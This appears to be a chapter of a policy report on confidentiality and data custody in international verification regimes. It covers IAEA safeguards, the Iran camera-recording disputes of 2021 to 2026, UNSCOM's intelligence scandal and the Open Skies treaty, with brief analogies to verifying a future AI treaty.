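Under the present regime, which the Board approved in 1997, the agency classifies information by sensitivity and opens each file only to staff who need it. The safeguards department runs its own information security and keeps its more highly classified material on a network with no connection to the internet. The chatbot it recently introduced for administrative work also runs offline on the agency's premises.

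The duty of secrecy also binds individual staff. Under the 1960s rules, an employee may disclose a confidential fact only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised to know it. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who breaks such a rule, but it has no police or criminal courts. A government that wanted to prosecute might first need the agency to waive the employee's immunity for official acts.

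A state that thinks the agency has disclosed its confidential information can complain to the Board. Under the standard agreement, either side can also take most disputes to an arbitral tribunal, whose decisions bind both, while claims for damage are settled under international law. A tribunal could award compensation for a leaked design but could not make it secret again, so a host state has to judge the agency mainly on how well it prevents leaks.

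### Secrets that stay on the premises

States regard some documents as too sensitive to send to Vienna even on these terms. Paragraph 8 of the standard agreement limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, and if the state asks, the agency must examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state does not have to send the documents anywhere, provided they remain available for "ready further examination". The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) adds that the documents normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal.

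An inspector might read an enrichment hall's drawings in an office at the plant and then return them to a cabinet that the agency seals. The host keeps the drawings but can't replace or alter them without breaking the seal.

The agreement also restricts how the agency may use design information. Inspectors use it to decide where to measure material, where to put cameras and seals, and what records the operator should keep. These decisions go into the subsidiary arrangements, the technical rules that accompany each agreement, so the agency keeps them even when the drawings remain with the state.

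By viewing sensitive documents without keeping them in Vienna, the agency can see material that some states would otherwise refuse to show it. It also has fewer secrets to protect from hackers.

The agency can't consult the drawings whenever it likes. If a satellite picture shows a new building a year later, an analyst in Vienna has to send someone to the plant to compare the two, and the host controls visas and entry. The one specialist who would have noticed something odd may never make the trip. The seal shows that someone has opened the cabinet, but it doesn't stop a government from destroying the contents. The agency would then know that evidence was missing but not what it would have shown. Paragraph 8 works well only while a state cooperates, and the agency would most want the drawings once cooperation stops.

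The same trade-off would apply to AI. A data centre could keep its training records on an encrypted on-site disk, with a cryptographic commitment in place of the seal, but the centre's owner could still delete them.

Paragraph 8 applies only to design information. It gives a state no right to keep its material accounts or the agency's camera recordings on its own territory, although Iran later withheld recordings.

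Two other devices let a state hide a process while still allowing the agency to check it. Under paragraph 46, a state can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out, and do not need to see what happens in between. Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can ask for "managed access", for example by choosing an inspector's route through a building. These arrangements must still leave the agency able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on there. (The United States reserves a broader right to exclude places on national security grounds.)

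The special accounting area suits nuclear material because mass is conserved. If 100 kilograms of uranium go in and 98 come out, someone has to explain the missing two. Computation has no equivalent balance. A chip can draw the same power whether it is training a forbidden model or a permitted one, so a verifier who measured only an AI cluster's inputs and outputs would learn less than a nuclear inspector does.

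### One camera image, from capture to the Board

Suppose a camera monitors the pond where a reactor operator keeps spent fuel. The agency and the state agree on where to put the camera, so the operator knows what is in view and can see the same scene by walking into the room. The camera takes a picture every few minutes, often enough that nobody could lift a heavy fuel cask out of the pond between shots.

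The camera sits in a tamper-detecting housing and digitally signs each picture, as the test ban's stations sign their readings. It also encrypts the picture, and the IAEA holds the key, so the host and the operator cannot read the file even though it is stored in their building. The exception is joint-use equipment, which the agency shares with a national or regional authority, such as the European Commission. Both can use its pictures.

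The file stays in the camera or in a sealed cabinet nearby until the agency collects it. The agency has almost finished replacing its cameras with a newer digital model. It says its surveillance, measurement and electronic sealing systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from failures per use, so the figure is not comparable with the share of data that the test ban's stations deliver.

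An inspector can collect the stored images on a visit, or the system can send them to Vienna or to a regional office in Canada or Japan. Remote transmission saves trips and reveals failing cameras sooner. It also prevents a host government from delaying the data by refusing an inspector's visa. The government could still cut the connection, but the agency would notice quickly. Remote links preserved continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where war has kept inspectors away from some sites. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of the material, and without it the agency can no longer rely on earlier measurements.

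Article 14 of the protocol requires a state to permit and protect these transmissions, including by satellite. However, either side can ask to settle the details in the subsidiary arrangements, and the need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive design information must be taken into account. A reluctant host can therefore negotiate over when and how the data leaves.

The IAEA's 2025 report does not give how many cameras the agency has or how many states permit remote transmission. According to the report, the safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment of all kinds in mid-2025, which had cost more than €259 million, and used them at its headquarters and in 59 states. Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force, at least 79 must have had none of this equipment on their territory, so the number of states that accept Article 14 is a poor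 guide to how many actually transmit.

Remote transmission of safeguards data is spreading. In the year to June 2025 the agency approved its routine use at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The agency also relies on it at Ukraine's central store for spent fuel, on the Chornobyl site. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists wider remote monitoring among the priorities the safeguards department wants funded.

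The agency's inspectors are the first people outside the plant to see the picture. A camera that records every few minutes produces over 100,000 images a year, most of which show an undisturbed pond, so software helps inspectors find the few that matter. The agency has authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. If a flagged picture shows a cask leaving the pond, the inspector checks whether the operator declared the movement.

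An inspector's findings go to a group of IAEA staff who evaluate everything the agency knows about the state, including samples, satellite images, trade data and the state's own declarations. The agency sends the state's safeguards authority a statement of the inspection's results within 60 days. It does not report to the plant operator, who has to ask the government for the results. The Board of Governors receives even less detail. Its annual Safeguards Implementation Report gives a conclusion about the whole country and would not normally mention a month of images from one spent fuel pond.

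The public gets the least information. It can read, for instance, that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The agency may also publish a list of a state's safeguarded facilities and the approximate amounts of material there.

### Leaked reports

Most publicly known leaks involve reports to governments rather than camera images or plant designs. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", but it was on a blog about arms control law by July 2015, two months after its date. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the Director General asked the Board to release only the opening statement, with its background and summary. The same blog had posted the report itself by May 2020.

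IAEA reports on Iran can leak within hours. On 4 June 2026 the Director General sent the Board and the UN Security Council the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which was marked for official use. That evening Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) quoted from a "confidential report seen by Reuters", which was almost certainly the same document.

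The people who leak these reports are hard to identify, and the agency may not be to blame. Each report has gone to dozens of diplomatic missions by the time a journalist sees it, and some of those missions want the contents in the news. The Director General can dismiss employees but has no power over diplomats. Iran nonetheless holds the agency responsible, and has complained that leaks and unauthorised access over two decades have damaged cooperation.

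Some reports legitimately become public soon after they are issued. An earlier report on Iran (IAEA, 2026) is dated 27 February, and the Board lifted the restriction on it on 4 March. Its release is in some tension with paragraph 5, under which summarised information on nuclear material may be published only if the state concerned consents.

The damage from such leaks is mainly political, because a report to the Board describes stocks, disputes and refused visits, not how to build a centrifuge. An AI treaty could also distinguish between the data and the report, but even a short report might be sensitive. Competitors would learn a good deal from reading that a named company used 50,000 chips for three months.

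### Intrusions and intercepted calls

Outsiders have also broken into the agency's computers. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than a hundred nuclear experts, stolen from an IAEA server. The agency said this was an old server that it had already shut down. In October 2013 it disclosed that malicious software had infected some of its computers, but said that no data from its network had been affected.

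Neither case shows that safeguards files were stolen. The cases don't prove that the files are safe either, since a competent intelligence service would not publish what it stole. The agency's assurances came from its own investigations, and member states had little means of checking them.

An inviolable archive and an isolated network cannot stop spies from learning what the agency is doing by other means. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the US government had intercepted phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, and Iranian diplomats. US officials were looking for grounds to deny him another term.

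In the year to June 2025, the agency finished a project to detect and respond to intrusions on its internet-facing network, citing a rise in criminal and targeted attempts. It was also replacing the entry controls, alarms and video monitoring at the department's premises, and expected to finish in early 2026. These measures are sensible, but they protect against outsiders more than insiders. The rule that staff see only the information they need limits how much any one insider can take.

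### UNSCOM: when inspectors' data reached intelligence services

The most serious abuse of inspection data on record involved the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which ran its own team in Iraq with UNSCOM's help.

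UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so it borrowed experts from governments, including some from intelligence and defence agencies. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, and inspectors needed intelligence to find them. The governments that supplied the people and equipment were well placed to see the information UNSCOM collected.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to the Washington Post, American operatives had hidden listening equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, in the system that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. US officials defended the eavesdropping, saying it helped the inspectors look for what Iraq had concealed. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone.

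By then UNSCOM had lost its access to Iraq. The United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM's inspectors return. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse to obstruct them. The reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss and gave later host states a precedent to cite.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they should not expect inspection data in return. These reforms addressed staffing and the flow of information, but they could not guarantee that donated equipment had no undisclosed functions.

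Unlike UNSCOM, the IAEA employs its inspectors, works under agreements that states have signed, and must get a state's consent to each inspector. But it too depends on governments for equipment. In 2025, 23 states and the European Commission ran support programmes for it. The United States supplied a system for measuring uranium cylinders at enrichment plants, and Germany paid for new software for a handheld radiation detector. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with this equipment. Given UNSCOM's history, a host state could still reasonably ask to take apart a sample of the devices, as Baker and colleagues propose for power sensors in data centres. If American companies supplied the monitoring chips for an AI treaty, China would presumably ask for the same.

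### Conclusions that other states cannot reproduce

When the United States accused China of a nuclear test, NORSAR could download the recordings and reach its own view. Nobody outside the IAEA can download the images from a spent fuel pond and do the same. If the agency concludes that a country has not diverted nuclear material, other governments have to decide whether to trust the agency.

The annual report was never a substitute for the data, and some specialists think it has become less informative. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complains that the report no longer shows whether inspectors met minimum goals for how much material they checked and how promptly, so readers struggle to see how much the problems it mentions affect the conclusion (FDD, 2017). The think tank accepts that the agency must protect confidential information, but argues that it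 could explain its reasoning better without revealing any.

The agency has explained how it allocates verification effort. For each state, it estimates how long the fastest routes to enough material for a bomb would take. It groups the routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and puts more effort into verifying the shorter ones. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to standardise the estimates, and by mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. Other governments can judge whether the method is sensible, but they cannot check whether the agency applied it properly to a particular state, such as Japan.

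The agency has checks on its work, but it carries them out itself. Several levels of management review each state's plan, committees drawn from more than one department review the evaluations of states, and separate teams re-examine a selection of the evaluations every year.

The agency's reassurances about a country are more credible to other states because it is known to withhold them when it lacks evidence. Thirteen states with very little nuclear material still operate under an old protocol that suspends most inspections and exempts them from submitting an initial report on their material. The agency now refuses to draw any safeguards conclusion about them.

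The agency may also disclose more about a state as suspicion grows. Paragraph 5 lets it give the Board as much detail as its duties require, so its reports on a state in dispute may describe that state's stocks and refusals at length. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, without having to prove that the state built a weapon. A state can therefore face consequences for withholding information, which the test ban organisation could not impose on Russia in 2019.

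Governments have mostly accepted these terms. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna thanked the Director General for the latest annual report and praised the agency's progress. Australia has good reasons for confidence, including its own experts and friendly intelligence services, but a small state without either has to take more on trust.

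Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, reduced their reliance on the IAEA's findings in 1991 by setting up a joint body, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries, but other states do not see inside the plants. Each government had to reveal secrets to a neighbour it had once feared, and the two agreed to this only after their rivalry had begun to fade.

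## Iran and the recordings from the agency's cameras, 2021 to 2026

From February 2021, the IAEA's cameras at several Iranian sites continued filming, but Iran kept the memory cards that held the recordings. The agency owned the cameras, and its standard models encrypt their pictures with a key that only the agency holds, so neither side could use the recordings without the other. Iran decided whether the agency would ever see them, although the arrangement looked like a fair compromise between custody in Vienna and custody by the host. There is no public record that the agency has seen any of the recordings.

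### What Iran had volunteered and what it owed

Iran's safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires, covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it. In 2015 Iran accepted much more monitoring in return for sanctions relief under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal with six world powers. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, to admit inspectors to its enrichment plants daily, and to let the agency film the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The workshops contain no nuclear material, so the safeguards agreement alone gave the agency no right to put cameras there.

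President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law, which the United States Institute of Peace has published in translation. Article 6 ordered the government to suspend inspections "beyond the Safeguards Agreement" after two months unless the other parties restored Iran's banking and oil trade. Article 9 threatened criminal penalties for officials who refused to carry out the law, which left Iran's negotiators little room to compromise.

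On 15 February 2021 Iran gave the agency eight days' notice that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures". Iran had a good legal case for stopping most of them, since the monitoring was its side of a bargain that Washington had abandoned. The exception was modified Code 3.1, part of the technical rules attached to Iran's safeguards agreement. It requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrives. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that Iran could not change the code unilaterally and that the agreement had no mechanism for suspending it, according to his report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021).

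### The understanding of February 2021

Grossi flew to Tehran and reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" on 21 February, two days before the law took effect. The cameras would run for three more months. The two sides did not publish the annex listing the equipment, but Iran's atomic energy organisation, the AEOI, announced the main condition. It would give the agency the data if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would otherwise erase the data (Davenport, 2021, *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*).

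Grossi knew that Iran might destroy the recordings, but argued that it would gain little by doing so, because nobody would then have any confidence in its programme. Iran therefore had a reason to keep the files while it wanted a deal, but no reason to hand them over before it got one. Parliament objected even to this understanding and voted 221 to 6 to review a report that called it illegal.

When the three months ended, the two sides disagreed about who had custody. On 24 May Grossi announced a one-month extension and said the recordings would remain "under the custody of the agency at every site". The same day Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that the AEOI would keep them. Four days later Iran told the agency that it had not extended the understanding and had only chosen not to erase the data for up to a month. Grossi described this correspondence in the IAEA's *Verification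 and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

The extension, if it was one, expired on 24 June. Iran did not answer Grossi's letters about what would happen next. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, said Iran would never give the agency any of the recordings, while a foreign ministry spokesman said the government had made no new decision about deleting them (World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires* quotes both). For the rest of the summer, the agency had only "informal indications" from Iranian officials that its cameras were still working.

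### Memory cards and the September deal

These cameras did not send their pictures to Vienna, and the agency's rule is that such equipment should not go more than three months without servicing. The agency had last been able to change the storage media in late May, so the limit fell around 24 August. Grossi asked for access between 21 and 29 August and did not get it. On 7 September he reported that Iran's conduct was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to keep a continuous record.

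The Board of Governors was due to meet on 13 September. *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (Davenport, 2021) quotes a European official as saying that a resolution against Iran had been "a near certainty". Grossi went to Tehran the day before the meeting and reached a deal that let inspectors service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under the joint seals of the agency and the AEOI. The text of the deal is in USIP's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*.

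Inspectors replaced the memory cards in the agency's cameras on 20–22 September 2021, almost four months after they last had access. Iran and the agency jointly sealed the stored recordings, so neither could open the store without the other noticing. The agency still had no right to the recordings, which Iran would release only if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force.

### The missing storage unit at Karaj

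The September deal did not get inspectors into the TESA complex at Karaj, where a workshop made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. The site was attacked on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran then took down the agency's four cameras without letting inspectors see them. The agency asked about the cameras on 9 July and 12 August, and on 30 August Iran offered to show them to inspectors.

Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September. Two looked intact, one was badly damaged and one was destroyed. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and placed the media under seal without examining it, so the agency could not tell whether the data was readable. The storage medium and recording unit of the destroyed camera were missing from the wreckage.

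The AEOI later said that sabotage had destroyed the records. Grossi doubted this. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* quotes him calling the disappearance "very strange." Because Iran controlled the debris for more than two months before any inspector saw it, the agency could not tell whether the explosion had destroyed a memory card or somebody had removed it afterwards.

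On 26 September Iran refused to let the agency install replacement cameras at Karaj. Grossi called this "contrary to the agreed terms" of the deal made two weeks earlier. Gharibabadi answered that Karaj was still under criminal investigation and had never been part of the deal. The published text doesn't settle whether it was, because it refers to "identified" equipment without naming any site. It also leaves the two sides to agree on how and when the work would be done.

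Iran agreed to new cameras on 15 December, again under the threat of a special Board meeting, and the agency had installed them by about the end of the year. Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Karaj workshop had restarted in August and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. No agency camera filmed that work, so when Iran began running 166 new machines at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, Grossi could say only that it would be "a logical conclusion" that they came from Karaj.

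### Removal of the cameras in 2022

In June 2022 the Board censured Iran over uranium traces that inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. Iran responded by removing the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal, including 27 cameras. More than 40 others, which the agency operated under the safeguards agreement, stayed in place. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct events. Iran let the agency reinstall some cameras in 2023, but they could not show what had happened while the equipment was gone.

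By then the agency's information differed sharply according to its legal basis.

| Subject | Legal basis | What the agency obtained after February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uranium and enrichment plants | Safeguards agreement | Regular inspections, though no longer daily on request, until June 2025 |
| Manufacture of centrifuge parts | 2015 deal | Sealed recordings that Iran kept; one storage unit missing; no filming at Karaj for about six months |
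| Centrifuges in storage | 2015 deal | Sealed recordings that Iran kept |
| Heavy water production | 2015 deal | No figures from Iran; satellite pictures showing that the plant was running |
| Early notice of new plants | Modified Code 3.1 | Iran stopped applying it; the agency says it had no right to |

The agency physically recovered three of the four storage units from Karaj but never gained the right to read them. Iran had made the release of all the recordings conditional on reviving the 2015 deal, which never happened. The UN sanctions that the deal had suspended returned in 2025.

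### Why sealed recordings did not preserve the record

In September 2021, Grossi hoped the agency could later put the pieces of a "jigsaw puzzle" together without a gap. That depended on three things, each of which Iran could prevent without breaking a seal: the cameras had to run throughout, every storage unit had to survive, and the agency had to read the data while it could still check it against what was at the sites.

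A camera with a full memory card or a dead battery records nothing, even if its previous card was well sealed. The cameras were not transmitting, so the agency could not detect a failure as it happened, and Iran controlled the visits at which inspectors would have found one.

Losing a camera's storage unit makes a country's centrifuge total uncertain beyond the period the unit recorded. The current total is the number at the last reliable count, plus those built since, minus those scrapped. Suppose the last count was 2,000 and the recordings show another 500, but a workshop could have built up to 300 more during six unfilmed months. The total is then between 2,500 and 2,800, and the 300-machine uncertainty remains on every later date, even if the cameras never fail again. The agency could narrow the range by counting every machine in the country, but only if it were sure that Iran had shown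 it every machine. Uncertainty about a few hundred centrifuges matters because a state could install that many at a secret site.

Delay would have made even a perfect set of recordings less useful. An inspector who sees a crate leave a workshop can ask the next day where it went. After two years, the crate's contents may be in use, dismantled or stored under a mountain, and the people who moved it may have changed jobs.

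Iran made release of the recordings conditional on relief from American sanctions. The agency had no say over those sanctions, so it could do everything Iran asked of it and still not get the data. The recordings were most valuable to the West as part of a restored deal, which would have needed a reliable starting count of centrifuges, and Iran could therefore use them as a bargaining chip. A cryptographic commitment could not have forced Iran to release them.

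### The strikes of June 2025 and February 2026

Until mid-2025, the dispute was mainly about monitoring that Iran had accepted voluntarily. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the dispute extended to Iran's binding obligations under the NPT.

The Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. This chronology comes from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

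Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections could resume, including at damaged plants. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding fuller reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Iran had twice granted the agency access under threat of censure in 2021, but the agency lost access after the Board censured Iran in 2022 and 2025, although Iran had other grievances both times.

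Iran let inspectors into each of its undamaged facilities at least once between June 2025 and February 2026, except for a power plant under construction, the AP reported on WTOP. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again suspended its work. In the following months, inspectors gained access to only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

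The largest gap in the agency's knowledge now concerns about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors last saw it on 10 June 2025, although the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. Grossi has estimated that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they didn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

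A new enrichment plant at Isfahan has also become a practical example in the argument over Code 3.1. Iran told the agency about the plant only in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

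On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Unlike Russia, which faced no formal finding when its test ban stations stopped transmitting in 2019, Iran has faced several, but none has led to the recovery of any data.

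The agency stated in its November report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. It lacked the evidence to reach that conclusion, and it did not accuse Iran of building a weapon.

### Iran's security argument

Iran had declared the plants at Natanz and Fordow to the agency and let inspectors in. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in two campaigns, both while Iran was negotiating with Washington. Israel, unlike Iran, has never joined the NPT and accepts no comparable inspections. In remarks carried by The New Indian Express in June 2026, Gharibabadi, now deputy foreign minister, argued that nobody can bomb safeguarded facilities, destroy the conditions for inspecting them and then blame Iran for the result.

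In October and November 2026 Trump spoke publicly of striking another site, Pickaxe Mountain. Iran told the agency on 3 November that such threats removed the legal and practical conditions for normal inspections. It also cites physical danger at the bombed sites, and its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, has called safe access "materially impossible".

Iran's strongest point is that the agency would share what inspectors find with other governments. The Board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. His reports go to the Board and the Security Council, and the United States sits on both. If inspectors found the surviving uranium and Grossi reported where it was, he would be giving a possible target to a government that has bombed Iran twice. Secrecy within the agency would not prevent this, because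 the report is meant to inform governments.

### The agency's legal argument

Grossi's answer is that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, a position he repeated in a letter of 13 October 2026. Iran may leave the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It has chosen to stay, so it keeps the treaty's duties as well as its benefits. If a threat of attack excused a state from inspection, any government with a hostile neighbour could claim the same exemption, and the agency would be unable to track nuclear material when governments were most tempted to build a bomb.

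Impossibility could also excuse only part of what Iran has withheld. A collapsed hall may be too dangerous to enter, but Iran could still send a written account of the uranium that was in it. The inspections at Bushehr show that inspectors can work in the country. Iran also does not deny the underlying duty. It has affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions permit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

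The agency has the better legal case, at least for written reports and undamaged sites. It has no equally strong answer to the danger that its findings could guide another strike. Grossi has offered to take Iran's safety and security concerns into account and proposed gradual technical steps. One such step might be for inspectors to confirm the quantity of uranium while the agency left its location out of reports to governments. This would require the Board to stop asking for the location.

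Iran's conditions have become harder to meet. In a joint statement to the Board in November 2026, Iran, China and Russia asked for credible assurances that attacks and threats would not recur (Al-Manar, *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*). The agency cannot give those assurances on behalf of the United States or Israel. At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

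On 29 November, AEOI head Mohammad Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi has said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the agency's statute. Iran wants him to apply that principle to the United States and Israel by name.

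### Did safeguards information reach Israel?

Iran has long suspected that the agency's monitoring helps its enemies. After the Karaj attack in 2021, it suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras. Grossi said it was "absurd" to think the cameras had played a part in sabotage and that nobody could tamper with them. Iran published no proof of a hack, but no engineer could justify ruling out tampering so absolutely. Iran also asked to examine the replacement cameras before installation, which Grossi described as routine.

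In November 2026 Eslami went further and accused Grossi personally of giving sensitive information to Iran's adversaries. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, published by the Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News, supports the charge mainly by noting that Israel attacked a day after the Board passed its resolution on 12 June 2025. It cites no document showing that data was transferred and includes no reply from the agency. The timing is weak evidence, since Israel could have planned its attack around the Board's vote without any information from Grossi. In the week after the attack, Grossi also said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which did not help Israel's case for war.

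The strikes do not prove a leak. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years, and Israel has its own spies and access to satellite images. The agency does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, so it could not have revealed it.

Iran has a more concrete worry about future leaks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency to stress that nobody should disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. The offer gives people with access to the files a reason to try to sell safeguards data, though it is not evidence that anyone has done so. After UNSCOM, a host state can reasonably raise the possibility.

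Israel receives some information without any leak, because it belongs to the IAEA and the agency circulates its confidential reports on Iran to member states. Those reports have included the size and enrichment of Iran's uranium stocks. Nobody has proven that the agency or its staff also passed on the underlying material, such as plant drawings, inspectors' notes or camera images. Outsiders cannot settle that question because they cannot see the agency's files or its records of who opened them.

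## Open Skies: aerial images held by both sides and available to all members

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The observing state and the observed state each obtain the images from a flight, and every other member can buy a copy. The treaty has no central archive, unlike the test ban and nuclear safeguards.

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow observation flights over each other's territory, but Moscow soon rejected the idea. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989 and extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Foreign ministers signed the treaty in March 1992, but it entered into force only in 2002 because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify it. By early 2021 members had made more than 1,500 flights, according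 to an article by arms control researcher Alexander Graef for the Carnegie Moscow Center.

### From the flight plan to the negative

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the text of the treaty. Canada is one of its two depositaries, the states that keep its official documents. Each member must accept up to a set number of flights a year and may make no more than that number itself. The limit was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Canada and 2 for Portugal.

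If Canada had wanted to photograph a tank depot in Russia in 2010, Article VI would have required it to notify Russia and every other member at the same time, at least 72 hours before its aircraft arrived. Russia could then have accepted the Canadian aircraft or insisted on supplying its own, which negotiators called the taxi option.

When the Canadian aircraft landed, Russian officials checked the covers over its cameras. The covers open only from outside, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in. The officials could also inspect the cameras, which had to be of a type the members had already certified. Any member may take part in that certification.

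Canada then submitted its proposed route. Russia had four hours to accept it or suggest changes, but those changes could not put any point on Russian territory out of reach. The flight could start no sooner than 24 hours after Canada submitted the route. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) points out that this is long enough to hide mobile equipment, though the flight keeps some element of surprise.

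Russia could put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each station where the crew operated a sensor. The aircraft had to fly directly between the points listed in the plan and could not circle over one place.

Article IX requires the images to stay on board until the flight ends and forbids the crew from transmitting them. Dunay and colleagues explain that the ban is meant to stop a state from using a flight to target an attack in near real time. The observing state waits at least a day for the developed pictures.

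The treaty specifies black-and-white film for the main cameras. After the flight, the crew seals each roll in a container while representatives of both states watch. Either state may develop the film, but it must let up to two officials from the other watch the unsealing and every step of processing and copying. A test strip on each roll shows whether the processing has degraded the picture. The work must be finished within three days if the host state arranges it, or within ten if the observing state does it at home.

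Canada would normally keep the original negative and give Russia a first-generation duplicate, copied directly from the original. If the aircraft had produced two original negatives, Russia could choose one and leave Canada the other. This discourages cheating because Canada could not know in advance which roll Russia would take. When the host supplies the aircraft, the observer chooses instead.

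### Requests from other members

Within seven days of leaving the observed state, the observing state sends all members a report on the flight, signed by both sides, with the route and the times at which each sensor was running. A third state can use the report to choose the images it wants. It then requests them from the observing state under Section IV of Article IX, naming the flight, the sensor and the stretch of recording, and pays an agreed price.

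The third state must also notify the host, so Russia would know if Portugal asked Canada for the pictures of the tank depot. But the treaty does not require Portugal to notify Russia if it then makes further copies of the pictures.

Article IX also requires states to use the images "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". The preamble describes those purposes loosely: greater openness about military activity, monitoring of arms control agreements, and the prevention and management of crises. It also mentions a possible extension to environmental protection. According to Dunay and colleagues, only state agencies may have the images, so a newspaper or university cannot order them.

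Each government interprets the images for itself. Members can take complaints to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a joint body in Vienna. The commission decides by consensus, so a state accused of misusing an image can block any decision against it.

### How much the cameras may show

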